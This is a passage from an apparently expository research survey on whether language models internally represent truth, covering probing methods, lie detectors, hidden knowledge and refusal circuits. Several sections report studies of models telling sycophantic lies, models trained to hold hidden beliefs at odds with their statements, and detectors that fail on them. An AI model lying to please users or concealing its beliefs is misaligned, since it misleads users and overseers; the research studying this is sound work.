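Consistency is a weak requirement, though. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

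The proof shows only that such probes are possible, because a model may not encode the number of letters in a way that a linear probe can read. So Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would pick up irrelevant features in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50%. In many runs, it instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

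In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews whom everybody agrees with, and gave her opinion of each review. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the result was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

The activations still contained information about the reviews, so these experiments count against the search method more than against the claim that truth can be decoded. But the Alice experiment also shows a problem with any method of this kind. Representing what the people in a text think can help a model predict the text, and those people's opinions can be just as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

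### Truth, common belief or recall

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and CCS on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, failed on statements containing "not". A probe that had learned how closely two words are associated would fail in this way, because it would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

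The failure may come from the training examples, because a probe trained only on statements without negation can succeed by tracking association instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data made their probes better on other negated statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer with better examples. They argue that even if models have beliefs, these probing methods are unlikely to find them. A probe that scores well on labelled statements may be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, or whether someone could verify it, and on most test sets these properties nearly coincide with truth.

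*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about the paper, rejects some recent arguments that language models have no beliefs. It points out that a system often has to track the truth to achieve other goals, and it treats whether language models do so as largely an empirical question. Decoding truth from a model's activations can't settle that question alone, because a belief normally guides what its holder says and does. A direction in the activations that a probe can read but the model never uses would be a poor candidate for a belief.

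A probe could also be detecting whether the model is recalling something it learned, true or not. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by separating two kinds of falsehood. A model may say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it has no information about her. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a real association between the two names, which often appear together.

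Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. To sort its wrong completions by how much they depended on the subject's name, they blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, from the name to the end of the sentence. They called an error "associated" if this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. About 16% of the errors were associated. They repeated the procedure with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, then measured how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

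| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

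They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, not whether the answer is true. The way they sorted the errors may exaggerate this, because it selects falsehoods that depend on the name about as strongly as correct answers do. The probes also did somewhat better than chance on associated errors, so the activations contain a little information beyond whether the model is recalling something.

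Still, the gap is large, and training the model to refuse produced a similar one. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it had learned to recognise missing information but not to distinguish wrong associations from right ones.

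This supports the malfunction reading for falsehoods about obscure subjects, because the model computes a usable sign that something is missing. For falsehoods built on strong associations, it supports the indifference reading's claim that the same process produces truths and falsehoods. Associated errors also rose with the subject's popularity, from 1% of sentences about the least popular subjects to 14% of those about the most popular.

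### Does the distinction survive a change of wording?

If a model represents truth in a general form, a typing error in a statement shouldn't affect that representation much. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's true/false set and the question-answering tests MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

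They altered the statements in ways meant to preserve the content. They added one to five typos, scattered punctuation marks through the text, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. Unlike most earlier studies, they trained as well as tested the probes on the altered text, so a low score couldn't be explained by a probe having seen only ordinary sentences.

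They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction penalty per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

On the original true/false statements, all three methods tested with Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The methods were a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True), which uses the model's output. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and P(True)'s fell fastest. The non-linear probe also got worse on the other three tests, most steeply on MMLU.

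Negation was an exception. It lowered the score for P(True) but did not affect either kind of internal probe, which suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how the probes were trained, not from the model's representations. Translation lowered the scores sharply even though it did not raise the text's perplexity.

Haller and colleagues then looked only at the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in the standard format. Separation started out better on these questions but decayed about as fast as on the full set. So a correct benchmark answer doesn't guarantee that the model will distinguish truth from falsehood when the same content appears in a different form. Separation wasn't reliably more robust on common topics either. It held up well for sociology and marketing, for example, but degraded sharply for high school US history, whose questions had lower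 perplexity.

The study is good evidence against a representation of truth that is independent of wording, but it may overstate how fragile the representations are. A few typos can turn a name or a date into something else, which removes information the model needs to judge the statement. The researchers also picked the best layer for each probe on the original text and used it for all the altered versions, so they could have missed a clearer signal in another layer. The models also differed a lot. On the true/false statements, the score fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and stayed almost flat for Gemma-3 4B.

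### Plain falsehoods and sycophantic ones

Other researchers kept the wording ordinary and changed the kind of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
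- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. This supports the malfunction reading, since arithmetic, geography and the plot of a novel share little vocabulary.

The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create examples of it, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who had already suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The model switched 8.5% of the time.

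In some of these "lies", the expert's opinion may have changed what the model represented as true, and a truth probe should not have flagged those switches. A Stanford physicist's support for option A is some evidence that A is right, and the model switched less often when it had been confident in its original answer.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on a test in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The test counted false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and true statements as lies. A probe that detected literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that detected compliance with the user's request close to 1. The result fits neither, so pretending to be dishonest seems to change how the model represents even simple statements.

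When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on each one. Cho and colleagues found something similar with question-answering datasets. Probes trained on a single dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, while joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

Ying and colleagues infer that models encode truth along directions that range from general to domain-specific. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process several times. New probes trained on what was left still worked within their own domains but were near chance elsewhere.

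However, a jointly trained probe could do well on every domain even if the model had no general representation of truth. If the model had a separate truth direction for each domain, a linear probe could add them together, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise. A better test is whether a broadly trained probe also detects a kind of falsehood absent from its training data, though they warn that it may still miss new kinds of deception.

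*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 specially trained models whose hidden beliefs were at odds with what they said. When ordinary models were merely prompted to lie, detectors got better as the models became more capable, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. But on the 13 specially trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

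A probe may transfer poorly because it learned some accidental feature of its training data, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks a general representation of truth. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to remove such features. They had a small Llama model play honest characters, such as a fact checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and found the three directions along which its activations varied most between characters. Probes restricted to these directions usually transferred better between datasets than probes that used the full activations. This fits the persona hypothesis, which holds that models learn to recognise truthful kinds of writer, but it doesn't show that models represent the truth of a statement separately from the character of its speaker.

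### How post-training changes the geometry

Ying and colleagues also compared post-trained chat models with their pretrained versions. They trained probes on ordinary truths and falsehoods and tested them on sycophantic lying. For the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the AUROC was 0.74 in both pretrained versions but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probe directions had also moved further apart, so post-training seems to have separated sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood inside the network.

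The result also held in Qwen models, but only when the researchers put stronger limits on the size of the probe's weights. Even in pretrained models, an AUROC below 0.75 is weak.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. If so, it supports the view that models adapt to rewards for approval, as the indifference reading predicts. But we would also expect this result if post-training had partly disconnected a sound truth-tracking mechanism from some answers. The comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the change, or whether the change in geometry caused the change in behaviour.

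### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by changing the activations along it. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2-13B statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". They then shifted the activations for false statements along a truth direction learned from statements about cities. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction scored only 0.33, although logistic regression probes were about as accurate at classifying statements.

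This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, or something close to it, when it labels statements. It is less clear that the direction represents truth. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, still scored 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain. The experiment also concerns statements written by others, and a model might use a truth direction to label those without using it when generating its own text.

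Cho and colleagues come closer to testing whether internal representations of correctness affect a model's answers. They report that steering Qwen2-7B along its correctness direction shifted its hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points. When they erased the relevant part of the activations, their probes did no better than chance. This erasure result shows that the probes depended on that information, but not that the model needed it to answer correctly.

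Ying and colleagues tested general and specialised directions separately, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specialised directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, lowering the odds by about 7%. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more.

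The most general direction is useful for detecting falsehoods but doesn't seem to help the model avoid them. It may have done badly because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy, and the test was purely factual. The specialised directions provide some of the causal evidence required for the malfunction reading, but their effects were small, and were largest when the model was already confident in the correct answer. Steering made almost no difference when the model initially preferred the wrong answer.

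## Facts a model encodes but does not state

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and still produced something else. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it represents rather than whatever scores well. Human ratings don't solve this problem because raters reward answers that look right to them.

### Knowledge as ranking

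A single answer is a poor measure of what a model has stored, since it can depend on the wording of the question or on luck in the sampling. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. They take every pair made up of one correct and one plausible wrong answer, score both, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

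K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scores based on the model's outputs are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct when asked to judge it. The score based on its activations comes from a trained linear probe. A model counts as having hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average K than every output-based score.

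One example is Gemma 2 9B's response to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
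| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", but less likely to generate "Volvo Buses" than any of the four, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, although the model usually answers "BMW".

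A perfect K shows that the activations favour the correct answers over the others, but not that they represent those answers as true. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so if it were used as a true/false classifier with the usual cut-off, it would reject every answer in the table.

### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average K than the best output score did for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

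For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Some of these successes could be luck, because a random ranking puts the right answer above nine wrong ones a tenth of the time. The result is more convincing for questions with many competing answers.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. This raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the model took the most probable token at each step. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. Repeated sampling therefore missed much of the hidden knowledge.

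### Where the signal sits in an answer

Chatbots usually put an answer inside a longer sentence, and a probe's accuracy depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at different positions in the free-form answers of four Mistral and Llama models. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe worked best at "Hartford". With the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer itself and 0.71 at the last token. Studies that read only the last token may have underestimated how much the activations reveal.

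Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers per question and sorted the results into patterns:

- The model refuses to answer at least half the time.
- It is right at least half the time, with or without occasional slips.
- It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time.
- It gives one right and one wrong answer about equally often.
- It gives more than ten different answers.

These patterns covered 96% of the Mistral model's errors on TriviaQA. A probe could identify questions with many different answers fairly well (AUROC 0.84) but was much worse at identifying consistent errors (0.67). Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, so they are hard to detect with either method.

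Yet a probe of the activations could sometimes identify the right answer even when the model consistently gave a wrong one. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including the group where the model mostly repeated a wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. These groups exaggerate the practical benefit because they were defined in a way that made the model's ordinary accuracy low. The 2.5-point gain in *Inside-Out*, measured over all questions, is a better guide to how often such a method would help.

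### Does the knowledge need a probe to find it?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model seemed to have hidden knowledge of which conclusions were valid.

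However, the model usually scored "YES" higher relative to "NO" when the conclusion was valid. The gap between the two scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

This looks like a malfunction, since changing one number corrected much of it. Training on human preferences didn't create it, because the pretrained version of the small model had the same bias toward "YES". But a badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the answers to a question rank by score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

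Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, simple features of the visible text, such as length, predicted correctness as well as probes did. Their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Such surface cues are less of a worry for *Inside-Out*, where right and wrong answers are mostly names of the same kind.

### Answers that are decodable but not selected

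Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examine models just before they produce the first token of an answer. They ask whether the right token can be read from the middle layers and whether the final layer ranks it first.

One study tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. A failure counted as "readable" if the right token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would be other people's birthplaces.

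| Method of reading the middle layers | Share of failures that were readable |
|---|---|
| The model's own output step, applied early | 23–42% |
| The same step with a correction fitted for each layer | 33–43% |
| A trained probe | 27–31% |
| A control probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

The control did about as well as chance, which is 11% with nine candidates. The other methods did clearly better, but all three agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

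Even when the correct answer can be read from a model's internal states after it gives a wrong one, the model may not encode the specific fact. For example, a model that outputs Rome as the birthplace of an Italian painter born in Turin could still rank Turin above the birthplaces of eight people from other countries if it encodes only that the painter was Italian. Random labels don't control for this kind of partial knowledge.

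Ruscio and Thompson explain the failures by a selection margin:

M = z(right token) − z(strongest rival)

Here z is a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If M is negative, the rival token scores higher than the right one, however clearly the right token showed up earlier. Raising the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes put it first in 83–92% of failures. Random changes of the same size almost never did.

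This shows that the right token lacked support in the final layer, but not that the model had stored the fact. Whoever makes the edit must already know the right answer, and readable failures were no easier to repair than unreadable ones. When the models continued from the corrected first token, they got only 31–38% of the full answers right.

Ruscio and Thompson's comparison of prompt formats is better evidence of a retrieval failure. For each model, they found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This made the right token the top prediction in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question. The models had learned these facts well enough to state them, but a change of format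 could stop the facts from reaching the output.

These are corrected figures. In an earlier version of the paper, Ruscio and Thompson processed the final activations wrongly, and they have withdrawn that version's claim that different models fail in different ways.

### Separating unlearned facts from unstated ones

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate ignorance from error by asking a model each question six times. If the model never answers correctly, they treat the fact as unlearned. If it always answers correctly, they treat the fact as known and change the prompt to see whether the model still gives the right answer. They exclude questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

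Across three models and two sets of questions, the new prompts produced wrong answers on 4–24% of known facts. The highest rates came from prompts that contained false answers to other questions. But even an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise", with one worked example, led to errors on 4–12% of known facts. Under this prompt, a Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean placed it in the Pacific.

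A further instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of those on unlearned facts. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because a model that normally answers a question correctly has a good chance of recovering after any change to the prompt. The difference still gives developers a practical reason to distinguish the two kinds of error, because rewording a question may recover a stored fact, but a missing fact has to come from outside the model.

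Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, apply a similar distinction to much stronger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it either by continuing the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or by answering a direct question placed after that passage. They counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions followed the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

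GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning and 11–12% even with it. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were recall failures.

Scale seems to help more with storing facts than with recalling them. Between the 1- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of unlearned facts fell from 85% to 23%, and a growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts the model had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded facts from rarely visited pages nearly as often as facts from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but recalled them directly much less often (63.3% against 84.6%).

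A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either encoding task, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. An encoded fact that the model gets right on three of the four questions is therefore a recall failure, so these figures overstate how often the model would give a false answer to any one question.

### What share of falsehoods could this explain?

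In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability instruction-tuned models gave to the possible first tokens of the right answer. In 16–47% of ordinary wrong answers, these tokens together received at least 20% of the probability, and the share of such answers rose with model size. But in about 80% of these cases, the model started with a right token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had stored "Adam Smith". Excluding these cases lowers the share to 3–10%.

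Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on answers longer than one token, depending on the model. But the token is also a clue. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris. To control for this, they compared right first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and had similar initial probabilities. Four models continued more confidently after the right token in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information beyond the clue, but many of the corrections could be informed guesses.

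The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Questions never answered correctly in 1,000 tries for which a probe ranks the right answer first | About 16% |
| Ruscio and Thompson | First-token failures in which a trained probe can read the right token | 27–31%, against 10–15% for the control |
| Yeom and colleagues | Wrong answers that began with a wrong token although right ones had at least 20% probability | 3–10% |
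| Sok and colleagues | Wrong answers corrected by supplying the first token | 20–50% |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5.2's failures on facts it could supply in context | Over 70% |

For small models asked about obscure people and products, most falsehoods probably concern facts the model never learned, or learned too weakly for any of these methods to find. For frontier models asked about Wikipedia facts, most of their falsehoods seem to concern facts they have stored. Neither conclusion applies to everything people ask. Wikipedia facts often appear on many other pages, so a test built from them will contain few of the one-off facts the singleton theorem covers. Even the largest models may not have stored an unusual acronym or a private person's birthday.

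Popular myths don't fit neatly into either group, because the model may have stored the myth itself. Probes score low at detecting consistent errors, which suggests that they often can't distinguish stored myths from real knowledge.

### Retrieval failure or indifference?

If falsehoods are local malfunctions, many should occur even though the right answer is recoverable, and this seems to be true of frontier models on Wikipedia facts. The errors also look like failures of retrieval. When the models built for reasoning that Calderon and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reverse questions, where direct recall was weakest. These questions don't need several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models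 retrieve the stored fact.

Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's final answer is more likely to be false when the model invents facts while reasoning.

The questions in these experiments were plain requests for facts, with no user opinion to flatter, and the models' failures to state facts they encoded depended on how rare the fact was, the direction of the question and the format of the prompt. These results don't support the indifference reading, which predicts that such failures should depend mostly on what raters like to hear. Sycophantic answers may be different, but testing that would require experiments that change the reward.

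Pretraining provides a better argument for indifference. Next-token prediction rewards a model for producing a fact where the text produces it. If articles usually name the band Oasis before the Boardwalk club, the model gets practice at recalling the club from the band but little at recalling the band from the club. Most models in Calderon and colleagues' study were worse at reverse questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. We would expect this from an objective that trains a model to continue text and doesn't require it to make a fact available for every question about it.

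So retrieval failures can be real and still come from a truth-indifferent objective. Output is still partly tied to knowledge, since frontier models directly recalled most of the facts they had encoded, and training can apparently strengthen that connection. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning to recall facts by default, but that reinforcement learning with automatic rewards can teach them to do it better.

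A retrieval failure also doesn't explain why the model states a falsehood. People with a name on the tip of their tongue usually notice that they can't produce it and can say so. When Gemma failed to retrieve "Volvo Buses", it could have declined to answer, but it gave "BMW" a probability of 76%.

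## Circuits that decide whether to answer

A retrieval failure produces a falsehood only if the model answers anyway. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. In a few cases, they can make a model invent an answer or decline to give one by changing those parts directly.

### Features, circuits and interventions

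A single artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They often do this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then label each direction by reading the texts on which it is active. When researchers use a probe, they choose the property in advance.

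A circuit is a group of features that raise or lower one another's activity as the model produces an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a simple circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

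As with truth directions, researchers test whether a feature affects the answer by steering, which changes the activation vector x to

x′ = x + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the size of the push. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The model then carries on from the altered vector. When Lindsey's team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the features do affect the answer.

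### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

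The best feature of each kind worked across all four subjects. One was active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the other for "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then asked the chat version of the two-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which suggests that ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

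Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect on the refusal rate, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The interventions were about twice as large as the activation vector, so they show that the features can change the model's behavior but are less informative about how much they normally influence it.

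These features also affect recall. Later in the network, some attention heads carry facts from an entity's name to the end of the question. They attend more to known names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces this attention even when the name is known.

These features may exist because recognising a name helps predict what follows it, much as tracking the board helps predict Othello moves. Ferrando and colleagues found them using a dictionary trained on the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. They suggest that post-training then reused the features for refusals.

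### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Without conversation formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but in a conversation it declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues regard guessing as the natural result of pretraining, and they looked for the circuit that later training had added to prevent it.

This is the default refusal that Michael Jordan's name suppresses. It comes from a group of "can't answer" features that the conversation format activates whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress it. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

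The same circuit can fail without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. The researchers' account runs as follows:

1. The conversation format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the known-answer and known-entity features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's name does.
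3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude doesn't begin a refusal.
4. Claude still has to name a paper, and it picks a famous one from Karpathy's field.

To test this, the researchers weakened the known-answer and known-entity features. This made the "can't answer" features more active, and with a strong enough intervention Claude declined to answer. They also asked Claude for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Claude declined, but strengthening the known-answer features made it invent a paper.

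Of the findings in hallucination research, this is the closest to a literal misfire. The model had a mechanism for declining to answer, a specific signal switched it off, and reducing that signal restored the refusal. The finding also suggests an explanation for invented academic references, which the singleton theorem couldn't explain. A model may have seen a paper's title and a researcher's name many times without having stored who wrote what, and the familiar name is enough to switch off the refusal.

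But the evidence comes from very few examples. The researchers traced circuits in a replacement model that only approximates Claude. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. So the circuit is probably real but incomplete, and the Karpathy case doesn't show how many of Claude's falsehoods arise in the same way.

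### Models that answer by default

Other models can recognise an unfamiliar name and still almost never decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in all four. Yet an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, found only two refusals and one hedged reply. The models show little sign of having a working refusal circuit, so it would be odd to call these falsehoods misfires of one.

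A small Qwen model declines more often, but its refusals seem to depend more on the date in the question than on any lack of knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, even though it got about two-thirds of those wrong.

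Kazei also found that pushing this model's activations along certain directions turned most of its wrong answers into replies that began as refusals. Only about a third of these replies became complete refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced complete refusals just as often. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so these directions seem to control how the reply opens and to have little to do with the stored facts.

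A search for a distinct feature behind the invented answers found none. When the model invents an answer, it seems to be answering as it normally does but without a fact it needs, as we would expect if its training objective were indifferent to truth.

The broadest of the newer circuit studies covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and extends some of its tests to models with 27 and 35 billion. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave them questions that have no definite answer, or that depend on a missing passage, along with answerable ones. Before the model produced its first token, they computed

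Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best declining token)

where z is a token's raw score. The model tends to answer if Δ is positive and to decline if it is negative. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811 for telling the two kinds apart. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

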